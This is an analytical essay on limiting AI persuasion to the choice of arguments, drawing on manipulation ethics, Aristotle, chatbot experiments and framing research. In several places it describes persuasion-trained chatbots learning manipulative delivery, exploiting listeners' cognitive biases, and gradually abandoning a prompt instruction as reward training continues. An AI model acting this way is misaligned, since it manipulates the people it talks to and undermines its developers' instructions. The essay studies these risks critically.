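# Restricting AI persuasion to the choice of arguments, with framing and delivery held fixed

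## The proposal and the objection it answers

Persuasive optimization means choosing messages, or training a model to write them, according to how far they move an audience toward a set conclusion. Advertisers and political campaigns have done this for decades by testing slogans against each other. Language models make it easier, because one system can write the messages, hold the conversations and adjust to the measured results. A content-only restriction is one proposal for making the practice acceptable. It lets the system optimize which arguments it gives but not how it delivers them.

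Suppose a city council wants to charge drivers for entering the centre at rush hour, and puts a chatbot on its website to discuss the plan with residents. Each resident rates their support from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The developer uses the difference as the chatbot's reward, the number that training tries to increase. At first, the chatbot may vary anything about what it says and how it says it. After enough conversations, it might greet residents by name, agree with their complaints about parking before arguing for the charge, quote the charge per day rather than per year, and describe a wheezing child to anyone who has mentioned having children. Training would have reinforced these habits because ratings rose after them, even though nobody told the chatbot to adopt them.

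The developer then has staff write forty arguments for the charge, on traffic speeds, bus revenue, air quality and so on, all in the same flat prose and at about the same length. The chatbot now controls only which four of the forty a resident sees. The greeting, tone and layout are the same for everyone. The chatbot is still rewarded for the rise in support.

The training method in this imaginary example is real. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations about 707 political issues to predict how far a listener's belief will shift at each turn. A chatbot can then draft several replies and send the one predicted to shift the listener's belief most. Training can also be done without human listeners. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small model practised on another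 language model that played the listener, using about 2,700 training cases. It became significantly more persuasive to language-model listeners, though still less so than the frontier models in the comparison.

### What is wrong with a message picked for its effect

The complaint against the unrestricted chatbot applies even when everything it says is true. Cars do pollute, some children do wheeze, and the daily price is correct. But the resident doesn't know why she is reading these sentences and not others. If a friend brought up asthma, she could take it as a sign that the friend thinks asthma matters to the question. The chatbot brought it up because doing so raised ratings among parents, and it would have mentioned the weather instead if that had raised them more.

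The philosopher Michael Klenk builds a theory of manipulation on this point in *Rethinking Manipulation*. On this "indifference view", a manipulator may be fully committed to a goal and plan carefully, but the influence is manipulative because the manipulator chooses a method without regard to whether it reveals reasons to the other person. A chatbot trained on ratings alone fits that description fairly well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many ethicists regard manipulative content as harmful in itself, because manipulated people are not in control of their own behaviour.

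In its strongest form, though, the objection condemns too much. It would count against barristers, who pick the points that will win, and against a doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking and leads with whatever has worked on other patients. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, point out that persuading someone requires wanting to bring them round to a view, and that wanting this is compatible with fairness. Their example is a climate expert who takes a sceptic through the evidence on both sides, confident that its weight will convince them. So wanting to change someone's mind cannot be wrong by itself. A more defensible version of the objection is that the resident changed her mind because of something, such as a warm tone, that has no bearing on whether the charge is a good idea.

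Fixing delivery looks like an answer to exactly this. Training can now raise the ratings only by finding arguments that work, so if the resident comes round, the likely cause is a claim on her screen that she can check and throw out. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses much the same test to separate persuasion from manipulation: persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. (Such a chatbot need not be feeble, either, since the experiments Simon reviews point to facts as a large part of what makes AI persuasive.)

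The restriction also reduces a practical problem. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) concede that the line between reasoning with people and manipulating them is hard to draw in practice, because the same conversation often contains both. They describe a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client's body. Anyone judging that conversation afterwards has to separate the two, which is easier if the developer of an AI coach lets it vary only the health evidence.

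A defender of the unrestricted chatbot could reply that every message has some tone, so the council may as well use the one that works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives a good answer to this type of argument, using the example of Jones, who is riding a subway car so crowded that he will inevitably bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door as it closes. He can't excuse this by saying that he was bound to bump into someone. Similarly, a fixed tone will still sway some residents, but nobody chose it for that effect, provided that whoever fixed it did not run the same tests beforehand.

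### Argument content, delivery and tailoring

Argument content is the claims, reasons and evidence that a message offers for its conclusion. Delivery is everything else about the message that can vary, such as tone, wording, emotional colouring, layout, order, length and pace. The claim that the charge would pay for new bus routes is content, while its place in the message and the number of sentences spent on it are delivery. Because order is part of delivery, a chatbot that shows four arguments cannot be free under the restriction to learn which sequence works best.

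Tailoring means fitting a message to what the sender knows about the recipient. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion* reports that psychologists call this "personalized persuasion" and lists personality, preferences and needs as things a sender tries to match. Tailoring can fall on either side of the proposal's line between delivery and content. The unrestricted chatbot tailors its delivery when it jokes with one resident and is formal with another, and its content when it gives the bus argument to people who don't own a car.

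The restriction rules out tailored delivery but is ambiguous about tailored content. The council could require that everybody get the same four arguments, in which case training finds the four that work best on the average resident. Or it could let the chatbot pick four for each person, based on what that person has typed so far. Both count as optimizing only the arguments, but picking for each person gives the chatbot far more scope to optimize.

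### Four conditions for rational persuasion

The proposal's moral appeal comes from the good reputation of rational persuasion, which means changing someone's attitude only by giving reasons that the person recognizes and acts on. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a summary of the usual view in bioethics, that rational persuasion "is always permissible" because appealing to people's capacity for reason shows them respect. They define rational persuasion by what the AI system supplies, which must be relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that the persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's own scrutiny.

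Mitchell and Douglas are more exact. On their account, a persuader A rationally persuades a listener B to take up an attitude, such as a belief or an intention, if:

1. A causes B to take up the attitude.
2. The only means A uses is giving B reasons for it.
3. B takes it up because B recognizes at least some of those reasons.
4. A intends all of this.

They claim only that the four are jointly sufficient. They find it plausible that each is also necessary, but their argument does not depend on that.

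They define a reason as a fact that really does count in favour of the attitude, so a lie cannot be one. Telling people that a glass of poison is water, for example, gives them no reason to drink it. Threats and bribes don't count as giving a reason either, because they work by creating a new incentive. The persuader must also state the reason explicitly. If someone splices split-second images of damaged lungs into a video of people smoking, the hidden message is true but still fails condition 2.

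Condition 3 deals with a subtler case. You phone a friend to say her old mobile is insecure and she should replace it. She doesn't care about privacy, but while you talk she notices how bad the sound is and decides to buy a new phone. You gave her reasons and she made the decision you wanted, but you did not rationally persuade her, because your reasons didn't influence her decision.

The chatbot's reward tracks only condition 1. The content-only restriction is meant to secure condition 2 by removing the other means of persuasion, but it works only if the staff keep false and irrelevant arguments out of the forty. The developer has little control over condition 3. A resident may skim four solid-looking paragraphs, conclude that a plan with so much support must be fine, and raise her rating without taking in any of the reasons. Her data would look the same as those of a resident who had weighed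 all four. Condition 4 requires intent, which the chatbot may not have, though the council can presumably supply it.

So the restriction and rational persuasion are different things. One is a limit on what a system may vary, the other a description of how a mind changed. A developer can comply perfectly with the limit and still not get the change of mind that was supposed to justify it. (Mitchell and Douglas also argue that persuasion meeting all four conditions can be wrong.)

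### Aristotle on bare facts and the defects of hearers

An early version of the proposal appears in the opening chapter of Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, from the fourth century BC. Aristotle complains that earlier handbooks explain how to rouse prejudice, pity and anger but omit the enthymeme, a deduction from premises that the audience already accepts. He writes that moving a judge to anger or pity is like warping a carpenter's rule before using it. He approves of the Areopagus, the Athenian court that tried intentional homicide, because it forbade litigants to talk about non-essentials. He thinks the handbook writers would have nothing left to teach if every court did the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002), "speaking outside the subject" was a term in Athenian law.

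*The Homicide Courts and the Dikasteria* (Lanni 2000) reviews the evidence on how well the rule worked. The rule barred litigants from listing their services to the city or attacking an opponent's character, and one ancient source says it also barred emotional appeals and introductions. Nobody knows how strictly the court enforced it. A very late source has a herald silencing offenders on the spot, but Lanni notes that enforcing the ban on introductions and emotion this way would have required quick literary analysis during every speech. In the six surviving speeches written for the homicide courts, Lanni found only three passages that use character in the forbidden way, whereas speakers in the ordinary popular courts did so constantly. In two of the three, the speaker introduces the forbidden material and then cites the rule as his reason for stopping. One of these speakers attacks his opponent's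 record as a soldier and adds that he could say much more if it were not unlawful. The sample is small, but it suggests that the rule changed how people argued, although clever speakers could still bend it.

The Athenian rule was in one respect stricter than the content-only restriction, because it limited what litigants could argue as well as how they argued it. It excluded even a true account of a man's war record, which is content. Litigants also faced opponents who could supply any awkward fact they left out, whereas the council's chatbot has no opponent to do so.

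Aristotle thought only some audiences needed this protection. Members of the political assembly, he says, decide about their own vital interests and can guard against irrelevance themselves. Jurors decide other people's affairs, so they listen for their own satisfaction and surrender to the speakers instead of judging between them. A resident who would pay the charge every morning is closer to an assembly member, while someone chatting idly about a policy that will never affect them is closer to a juror. Many political conversations with chatbots are probably of the second kind.

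Aristotle returns to the subject at the start of Book III, where he discusses style and delivery. By delivery he means only the volume, pitch and rhythm of the voice. He treats wording and arrangement separately, whereas the term here covers all of them. He says that in fairness we ought to fight our case with "no help beyond the bare facts". But he grants that other things affect the result considerably, "owing to the defects of our hearers", so a speaker has to study these things even though they are unworthy. He also accepts that how something is said affects whether others understand it, though less than people suppose, and observes that nobody uses fine language to teach geometry.

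Both concessions are problems for the restriction. If wording affects understanding, then the council's flat prose already affects how people understand the forty arguments, perhaps helping some and obscuring others, and it is not obvious that a developer can hold delivery fixed while leaving the choice of arguments free. If delivery works because of defects in the hearers, a flat voice doesn't remove those defects. People who are swayed by a fine voice may also misjudge evidence, and a chatbot that must leave out thirty-six arguments in every conversation has many chances to learn how to exploit that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about nudges that only provide information, since choosing which facts to present might itself be manipulative. It is unclear whether anyone can separate an argument from its delivery well enough to build a system on the distinction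 and, if they can, whether the choice of arguments is enough by itself to exploit people.

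## How a system can be built to choose only its arguments

Call a message a pair (c, d), where c is its argument content and d its delivery. Let Δ(c, d, x) stand for how far the message moves listener x toward the persuader's conclusion. An unrestricted persuader searches for the pair that works best on average:

maximize E[Δ(c, d, x)] over both c and d

E is the average over everyone who will see the message. Under the content-only restriction, the developer sets delivery to a single value, d₀, and the system searches over content alone:

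maximize E[Δ(c, d₀, x)] over c

In the council's case, c is any set of four arguments out of the forty, so the chatbot has 91,390 messages to choose from. (If it could choose the order as well, it would have 24 times as many.)

This version finds one set of arguments for everybody. In the tailored version, the system searches for a rule that turns some information z about the listener into a choice of arguments:

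maximize E[Δ(c(z), d₀, x)] over rules c(z)

How much z helps depends on how much listeners differ. Suppose half the residents drive to work and half take the bus. An argument about faster traffic moves drivers by 8 points and bus riders by 1, while an argument about new bus routes moves bus riders by 10 and drivers not at all. If everyone must see the same argument, the one about bus routes is best, with an average gain of 5 points. If the chatbot can find out how each resident travels, it can raise the average gain to 9 points while keeping the wording of both arguments the same. In theory, tailoring never does worse than the uniform choice, because the system can always ignore z. In practice, a system that guesses wrongly about its listeners can do worse.

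*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) presents an economic model with nearly the same split. In its example, a clothing brand writes one slogan for a whole product line and sets a separate discount for each product. The slogan is framing, which determines what a shopper believes at the outset. The discount is a signal, because shoppers can learn from past sales what a large discount tends to mean. The brand can optimize the discounts alone, the slogan alone, or both together. Optimizing the discounts with the slogan fixed corresponds to the content-only restriction.

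Dütting and colleagues point out that framing which varies with the facts works just like a signal, so d₀ has to stay the same whatever the arguments are. If the council's website had a green background only when there were good air-quality figures to show, visitors could infer good figures from the colour alone. Their model also shows that fixed framing need not be neutral, since it sets the belief from which every later signal starts. The restriction does not determine which d₀ a developer should use.

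### A chatbot that argues about tuition fees

*Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) describes an early example of the tailored version, a chatbot that argues about the £9,000 a year that most UK universities then charged for tuition. The chatbot can use only prewritten sentences from an argument graph, a network in which each node is an argument of one or two sentences and each arrow means that one argument attacks another. The researchers wrote 146 arguments by hand, using material from newspaper articles and online forums. They arranged these into one graph of 106 arguments for abolishing the fee and another of 119 for keeping it, with many arguments in both.

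The chatbot opens by stating its goal, for example that universities should keep the fee. The user can't type a reply. Instead, she ticks her objections on a menu, or ticks a box to say that none apply. The chatbot answers with arguments against the objections she ticked, then shows her a new menu of objections to those arguments. This repeats until she has no more objections or the chatbot has no more arguments to answer them.

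To choose well among its possible answers, the chatbot needs to predict how she will react. Its model of the user has two parts:

- **Beliefs.** The researchers divided the arguments into 13 groups and had 80 people rate how far they agreed with each argument in a group. They then fitted a distribution to the ratings for each argument, with room for several peaks where opinion was split.
- **Concerns.** These are the things an argument touches on, such as student finances, fairness or the economy. At least 40 people per group labelled the arguments with concerns. Another 110 people ranked the concerns by importance, took a ten-item personality test and answered questions about their age, sex and children. From these answers the researchers trained decision trees that estimate, for any two concerns, how likely a given person is to care more about one than the other.

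Every new user takes the same personality test before the chat, so z includes her personality. For instance, the tree that compares the economy with fairness splits people by conscientiousness and neuroticism. This profiling affects only which arguments the user sees, though it is the kind that people tend to worry about in political advertising.

There are far too many possible conversations to check them all, so the chatbot uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. Starting from the current point in the conversation, it follows a promising line of replies and adds a new branch at the end. It then plays out the rest against a simulated user and passes the score back up the tree. The simulated user draws its beliefs from the fitted distributions, ranks the objections it believes by belief and concern, and raises a random number of them, starting from the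 top. After 1,000 simulations, the chatbot makes the move with the best score. Each reply took between half a second and five seconds.

The score for a finished conversation D is a product of two numbers between 0 and 1:

Reward(D) = ConcernScore(D) × predicted belief in the goal at the end

ConcernScore measures how well the chatbot's arguments match what the user cares about, compared with the replies it did not choose. For example, if the chatbot uses an argument about the economy when it could have used one about fairness, and the model gives a 75% chance that the user cares more about fairness, that turn scores 0.25.

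The model calculates the belief term by following the attacks through the graph. Suppose the user's estimated belief in the goal is 0.4, and she raises an objection with an estimated belief of 0.6. The objection cuts belief in the goal to 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.16. The chatbot replies with an argument rated at 0.7, which cuts belief in the objection to 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.18. Because that is below 0.5, estimated belief in the goal rises by 82% of the gap between 0.16 and 1, to about 0.85, which is more than double its initial value.

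The method worked less well on real people. Hadoux and colleagues recruited 261 British adults online and had usable data from 245. Each participant marked a position on abolishing the fee on a slider from −3 to 3, excluding 0, and the chatbot then argued for the other side. It chose its replies by tree search for 126 people. For the other 119, it used the same rules and graphs but picked at random from the available replies.

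The strategic version moved people 0.162 points toward its goal on average, and the random version moved them 0.139. The before-and-after change was statistically significant for the strategic version (p = 0.018) but not for the random one (p = 0.836). Hadoux and colleagues call the results modest but conclude that the strategic version is better. That conclusion seems too generous, because they report no test of one version against the other, and the averages differ by 0.023 points on a six-point scale. With the strategic version, 51.6% of people moved toward the goal and 41.3% moved away from it, compared with 48.7% and 37.0% with the random version.

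Even the small advantage may come from responding to what people say and have little to do with beliefs and concerns. The random version left one of the user's objections unanswered in 19% of conversations, compared with 2% for the strategic version. In conversations where the chatbot answered every objection, the random version did slightly better, with an average shift of 0.203 points compared with 0.165.

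The system is also not quite content-only by the definitions used here. Tree search plans when to use each argument, and the chatbot may put several arguments into one turn, so order and length both vary. Some of this is hard to avoid in a conversation, since an answer has to come after the objection. Wording also has a less obvious effect, because the people who rated the arguments read particular sentences. If a clumsy sentence made a good argument less believable, the chatbot's model would have recorded the argument as weak.

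### Asking people what they care about

A much simpler kind of tailoring did better in *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot* (Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues, 2019), where the researchers tried to persuade meat eaters to eat less meat. Their earlier paper, *Argument Harvesting Using Chatbots* (2018), had shown that a chatbot with little or no knowledge of a subject can collect usable arguments by asking people for them. For the 2019 study, they took their arguments from surveys of meat eaters and vegetarians.

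In one study, a chatbot asked each person whether they were more concerned about meat's effect on their health or on the environment and animals. The strategic version then presented twelve arguments about the concern they chose. The baseline version asked the same question but presented six arguments about each concern, regardless of the answer. Before and after the chat, people rated whether they would consider eating less meat on a five-point scale from "definitely wouldn't" to "definitely would".

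With 50 people per chatbot, the strategic version raised intentions to eat less meat by an average of 0.64 steps, compared with 0.2 for the baseline. The researchers also tested versions of both chatbots that asked "Why do you eat meat then?" after every argument the person accepted. Many people found this irritating, and the average gains were smaller, at 0.44 for the strategic version and 0.1 for the baseline. Of the 100 people who talked to either strategic chatbot, 50 became more willing to cut down and none became less willing. Of the 100 who talked to either baseline chatbot, 20 became more willing and 10 became less willing.

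The comparison isolates the effect of content fairly well. Half the arguments in every chatbot described the benefits of eating less meat and the other half described the harms of eating it, so the strategic version had no advantage in framing. People disagreed with about 3.5 of the twelve arguments whichever version they talked to, or about 4 with the extra question. The baseline's off-topic arguments were therefore no less acceptable, but they didn't lead people to change.

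The study has weaknesses. It is easy to say that you might eat less meat, and someone who has just declared a concern for animals may feel some pressure to be consistent after twelve arguments about them. Chalaguine and colleagues also did not check whether the arguments were true. They chose them by having meat eaters vote for the ones that communicated their message best, which is partly a vote on delivery. The library had therefore already been selected for good wording before the chatbot chose from it.

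A single question may have worked so much better than a personality test and a thousand simulations because asking someone what matters to her plausibly gives a better z than inferring z from her neuroticism score. The two studies are not strictly comparable, though, because their topics and scales differ.

### What changes when the persuader can write

Neither of these chatbots could write its own wording, so their designers hardly had to enforce a restriction. A language model, however, generates new wording in every reply. Two experiments in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) show how much this can matter.

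In one game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about their effects. The target is missing four of the nine facts. It will pick the persuader's proposal if it learns two particular facts, but a different one if it learns all four, so the persuader has to withhold something. The target in the first experiment was a program that responded only to facts, so tone and wording could not affect it. In effect, this imposed the restriction from the listener's side.

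OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, won 65% of these games when it could see what the target knew and valued. It won only 6% when it had to find this out by asking, no better than revealing facts at random. Human persuaders won 22% and 29%, respectively. With delivery held fixed, o3's success therefore depended almost entirely on being given that information.

The second experiment replaced the program with people, who played the same role with the same assigned preferences. o3 won 51% of games without any information about the target, and seeing the target's preferences gave it no significant further advantage. Moore and colleagues think rhetoric explains part of this. People are also more forthcoming than the program, which never volunteered information, so better wording can't explain the whole difference. The samples were also small. After the researchers removed games in which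 the target had misjudged their own assigned preferences at the start, 43 remained in the condition where o3 won 51%. Still, the persuader's task was the same in both experiments, and o3 was good at persuading people it knew nothing about, despite having been very bad at choosing facts for a target whose preferences it hadn't seen.

### Four ways to restrict a language model

The easiest way to impose the restriction is to ask for it in the prompt. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* used a prompt containing the line "your only instrument of influence is information". But the prompt also told the model to "decide how to communicate that signal", which left delivery up to the model, since the purpose was to set up a persuasion game and not to restrict anyone. A stricter prompt could demand a flat tone and forbid emotional language, and a good model would mostly comply. But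 if the developer keeps training the model on persuasive success, the training will reward any lapse into a warmer tone that raises ratings, and the model will gradually stop following the instruction.

Formal rules of debate have a similar gap, because they limit the role a sentence can play in the debate but not how it sounds. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), for example, describes PERSUASIO, a platform for political debates between people and language models. Its rules come from a formal theory with six kinds of move, such as claiming, asking why and conceding.

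A developer can instead change what training rewards. The ordinary practice, as in *ToMAP* (2025), is to base the main reward on the message's persuasive effect. *ToMAP* adds four smaller terms, each with a weight of one tenth, for format, tags, repetition and excessive length. It includes the repetition term because the model tended to repeat its earlier turns instead of finding new arguments. These terms discourage repetition and excessive length, but the model can still use other delivery tactics to persuade.

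To reward content only, the developer would have a second model reduce each message to a bare list of claims, then show the list to a real or simulated listener and base the reward on the listener's reaction. Such lists are easy to produce. *ToMAP* already uses a prompt that asks for claims as "simple, concise sentences" with no elaboration. But if the message calls exhaust "the poison our children breathe" and the list keeps that phrase, the reward will include its emotional effect. A simulated listener trained on people's reactions to full messages could cause the same problem, since its scores would reflect how such claims are usually worded.

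This method also does not fix delivery at d₀, which the formula requires. It only stops rewarding delivery, which removes one influence on d. The resident still receives the full message in whatever style the model learned in earlier training, and that style may vary from one resident to the next.

A firmer arrangement has one component choose the claims and another write them up in a set style. Several recent systems divide the work this way, though none was designed to hold delivery fixed. *AI Realtor* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that writes property listings. The system predicts which selling points a house has, picks the ones that suit a particular buyer, and passes them to a language model that works out how best to present them. Potential buyers preferred its descriptions to those of human experts in 70% of comparisons, and the two were about equally accurate on the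 facts. Because the writing step was also designed to persuade, the result doesn't show how much of that preference came from the choice of selling points.

Tailoring can also lower the standard of accuracy, as it does in Wu and colleagues' system. The system gives each selling point, such as "bright room", a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the house, and the normal threshold for using it is 0.5. For the personalized list, the system adds a bonus if the buyer has said that the feature matters to her. As the rule is written, a room that scores 0.45 for brightness could be listed as bright only for a buyer who loves light. A later step checks accuracy, but a restriction on delivery would not prevent this problem.

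Dividing a system into a planner and a writer may not separate content from delivery. In *ARGUS* (2026), the planner assigns each subtopic to logos, pathos or ethos (appeals to reasoning, to emotion and to the speaker's character) based on how much resistance it predicts from the audience. The system therefore optimizes the emotional tone before the writer produces any text.

Even when one component chooses the arguments and another writes them up, the framing can change if the writer is trained on persuasive success. The writer could learn, from the same ratings used to train the chooser, to make every claim sound urgent. The writer's training therefore has to finish before the persuasion experiments begin, and the writer should not see anything about the listener. It should also receive claims as numbers from an agreed list, because free text would let the chooser influence the wording.

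Developers will be tempted to relax these rules, and *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests the temptation will be strong. For four weeks, 54 people received daily messages encouraging them to exercise and rated each one's helpfulness from 1 to 5. When the app picked at random from four templates written by psychologists, the average rating was 2.62. When an algorithm learned from the ratings which template to send, the average was 2.76. When a language model personalized the wording, the average was 3.79, whether the language model or the algorithm chose the approach.

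By those numbers, a better choice raises the helpfulness rating by about 0.14 points and freer wording raises it by about one. The study did not measure persuasion, and its algorithm chose among techniques, such as stressing gains or losses, rather than among arguments. The algorithm also had only 191 ratings of its template messages to learn from. Hofer and colleagues think people liked the language model's messages mainly because the messages responded to what each person had written that day, which a writer that never sees the listener's words cannot do.

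The strictest option is the council's original one, in which the model may only select arguments from an approved library. Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots*, distinguish chatbots that follow fixed rules to predefined replies from those that use machine learning to find the most fitting reply in a stored collection. A language model restricted to a library would belong to the second type. It could read whatever the resident typed, which the tuition-fee chatbot could not, while outputting only the numbers of four arguments. Hadoux and colleagues mention a later chatbot by Chalaguine and Hunter that worked similarly, matching what users typed to a collection of over 1,000 crowdsourced arguments.

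Only a library of prewritten arguments lets a person read everything the system might ever say. But a library doesn't fully hold delivery fixed. Its entries are worded differently, so delivery varies with the argument, as d(c), instead of staying at d₀, and a chatbot rewarded for results will favour arguments that happen to be well written. The staff can also undo the restriction. If they review the ratings every month, drop the weakest entries and write replacements in the style of the strongest, they are optimizing delivery by hand, and after a year or two the prose may no longer be plain.

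The council could easily fix the staff problem by keeping the ratings away from whoever writes the library. For the wording problem, it could write each argument in, say, five plain versions, show each resident one at random, and score the argument by its average across all five. The chatbot would then gain less from a single wording that happened to work well. This needs more data, and it assumes that five wordings can express the same argument.

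## Whether arguments can be separated from the way they are put

If the council writes an argument in five plain versions, it assumes that all five express the same argument, and it needs a way to check this. The simplest way is to compare truth conditions, the circumstances in which a sentence would be true. On this view, two wordings that are true in exactly the same circumstances have the same content, and any difference between them is delivery. "The charge is £5 a day" and "the charge is £25 for a five-day week" would then be the same argument.

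### Same truth conditions

Equivalence framing means using logically equivalent descriptions that produce different responses. In the standard example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that under Program A "200 people will be saved", while Program B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another 155 students read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

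Tversky and Kahneman found that 72% of students chose the certain outcome when the options were described in terms of lives saved, but 22% did when they were described in terms of deaths. They call the two problems "effectively identical", and they saw the same reversal among physicians and university faculty.

A chatbot that could choose between "saved" and "die" when describing the same outcomes would have a lot of influence over a decision about lives at risk, without giving anyone a new reason. If two wordings count as the same argument when they are true under the same conditions, the choice between them is part of delivery. The developer would then pick one wording for everyone, and training could not change it.

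Most equivalence framing is weaker. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) reviews several meta-analyses, which put the average effect at about half a standard deviation for risky choices like the disease problem. For labels such as "75% lean" and "25% fat" on ground beef, one estimate is about a quarter of a standard deviation. For health messages that stress either the benefits of acting or the drawbacks of not acting, the average is close to zero. But the choice of units can have a large effect. In one field study, four times as many people joined a savings program when an app described the deposits by the day instead of by the month. The unrestricted chatbot also quoted the charge per day.

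The test handles these cases well, but it is too coarse for others. Sequoiah-Grayson (2006) explains in *Information Flow and Impossible Situations* that, on the classical theory of semantic information, logically equivalent sentences carry the same information and logical truths carry none. The proof of a theorem would then have no content. Suppose the council says that 3,000 cars and 100 buses cross the bridge each morning, with an average of 1.2 people in each car and 50 on each bus. Adding that the buses carry more people than the cars doesn't change the message's truth conditions, because this follows from the figures. But the comparison is the point of the argument, and most residents wouldn't work it out themselves.

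Order poses a different problem. The same claims are true in any order, so order counts as delivery, which seems right, but it still affects people's judgments. In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people think better of someone described as "compassionate, stubborn, and envious" than of someone described as "envious, stubborn, and compassionate". In a large recent replication that Flusberg and colleagues describe, people endorsed about 7% more positive descriptions of a person when a positive trait came first. This happened even when the experimenters said that a computer had shuffled the list, so people were not simply assuming that the speaker had put the most important trait first.

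The council could therefore show its four arguments in random order. This doesn't remove the effect of order, but it gives every argument the same chance of coming first. A fixed order, such as the order in the library, would be worse because the chatbot could choose which argument came first by leaving out the ones before it. Random order requires each argument to make sense alone. A reply has to follow the objection it answers, so the staff would need to put both in one entry.

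### Same inferences

Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, argue that people need not treat logically equivalent descriptions alike. A participant in an experiment always learns how somebody chose to describe a fact as well as the fact itself, and that choice may be evidence.

Their argument needs only a little probability. Suppose a speaker can use frame A or frame B, and C is some background fact that matters to the listener's decision. Suppose also that the speaker is more likely to use A when C is true than when it is false:

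P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

Hearing A multiplies the odds of C by the first of these probabilities divided by the second, which is more than 1. Hearing B multiplies the odds by a number below 1. It follows that

P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

A rational listener should therefore react differently to the two frames, even though they are logically equivalent. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage.

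People tend to mention whatever has turned up more often than they expected. In one experiment, people rolled a die with black and white sides six times and described the result. When each colour had come up three times, 83% of people reported the number of blacks if only one side of the die was black, but only 36% did so if five sides were black. A listener who initially thinks the two dice equally likely should therefore be about 70% confident that the die has only one black side if she hears "black three times out of six", and about 21% confident if she hears about the whites instead.

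Listeners seem to pick up on this without noticing. In another experiment, people were asked for either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". They poured water from a full cup into an empty one, then set one of the two on a marked square. Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the cup that had started full. By the same logic, a doctor who quotes a treatment's death rate instead of its survival rate is hinting that the death rate is unusually high.

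It is less clear whether this explains the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie showed people a full description of both programs, asked which they preferred, and had them describe the programs to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the certain program, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. So "200 people will be saved" is some evidence that the speaker favours the program. But most people described the gamble using both lives saved and deaths, which the original problem does not do, and Sher and McKenzie say "we do not know" whether leakage is important in such problems.

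Their work suggests a stricter test, on which two wordings have the same content only if a listener can draw the same relevant inferences from both. By that test, much more of a human speaker's wording counts as content. The chatbot still should not be free to choose its frames, because its choice would leak no information about C. A system that says "saved" because the word persuades people will say it whether or not C is true, so the two probabilities in the first inequality are equal. A resident who is used to ordinary conversation will probably draw the inference anyway. Fixing the frame deprives her of no real information, and it stops training from exploiting her habit of drawing that inference.

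Holding the frame fixed doesn't stop a reader from misreading it. Sometimes whoever writes the frame can avoid this by giving both halves, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 will die", or by using a symmetrical wording. Flusberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who read that "girls do just as well as boys at math" tended to conclude that boys were naturally better at it. The bias disappeared when the wording was "girls and boys do equally well at math".

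### What a sentence implies

The example about girls and boys involves implicature, which is what a speaker conveys without stating it. If you ask a friend about her blind date and she says only "He was nice", you can guess that there won't be a second date. Implicature may also mean that the two versions of the disease problem aren't equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", which would make the outcomes different. Flusberg and colleagues report that adding the word "exactly" removed the framing effect in Mandel's experiment, but other studies conflict with this.

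It makes sense to treat what a message implies as part of its content, since people form beliefs from it and those beliefs can be false. Paltering, which uses true statements to create a false impression, often works this way. But implied reasons fit poorly with rational persuasion, because Mitchell and Douglas require the persuader to state reasons explicitly. The staff should therefore look for claims that an argument implies and either state them explicitly or rule them out.

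Separating arguments from the way they are put is hard, because what a sentence implies depends on the sentences around it. Suppose one entry in the chatbot's library states that traffic in another city fell by 15% in the first year of its charge, and a second entry states that the city has kept its charge for twenty years. A resident who reads both will probably conclude that traffic stayed down. Neither entry states this, and an editor checking each separately would find nothing wrong. No editor will read every set of four entries the chatbot could combine.

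### Choosing reasons is a way of framing

Emphasis framing means directing attention to some considerations on an issue rather than others. In a 1997 experiment by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, which Flusberg and colleagues recount, students read a news report about a proposed Ku Klux Klan rally at their university. The headline and a few sentences presented the rally as a test of free speech to half the students and as a risk to public safety to the other half. The students who read about free speech were more tolerant of the rally.

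The two groups of students differed in how much importance they gave to free speech and public order, and this accounted for the difference in tolerance. The researchers also checked whether the reports had simply brought certain ideas to mind. If they had, students should have been quicker to recognize related words, such as "liberty" after the free-speech version or "danger" after the safety version, but they weren't.

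It is hard to call this delivery, because the risk of violence is a reason to oppose a rally and the restriction of speech is a reason not to ban it. The political communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing as selecting some parts of a situation and making them stand out in a message. The restricted chatbot does this when it picks four arguments out of forty. A resident who gets four arguments about asthma will think of the charge as a health measure, and one who gets four about bus revenue will think of it as a tax.

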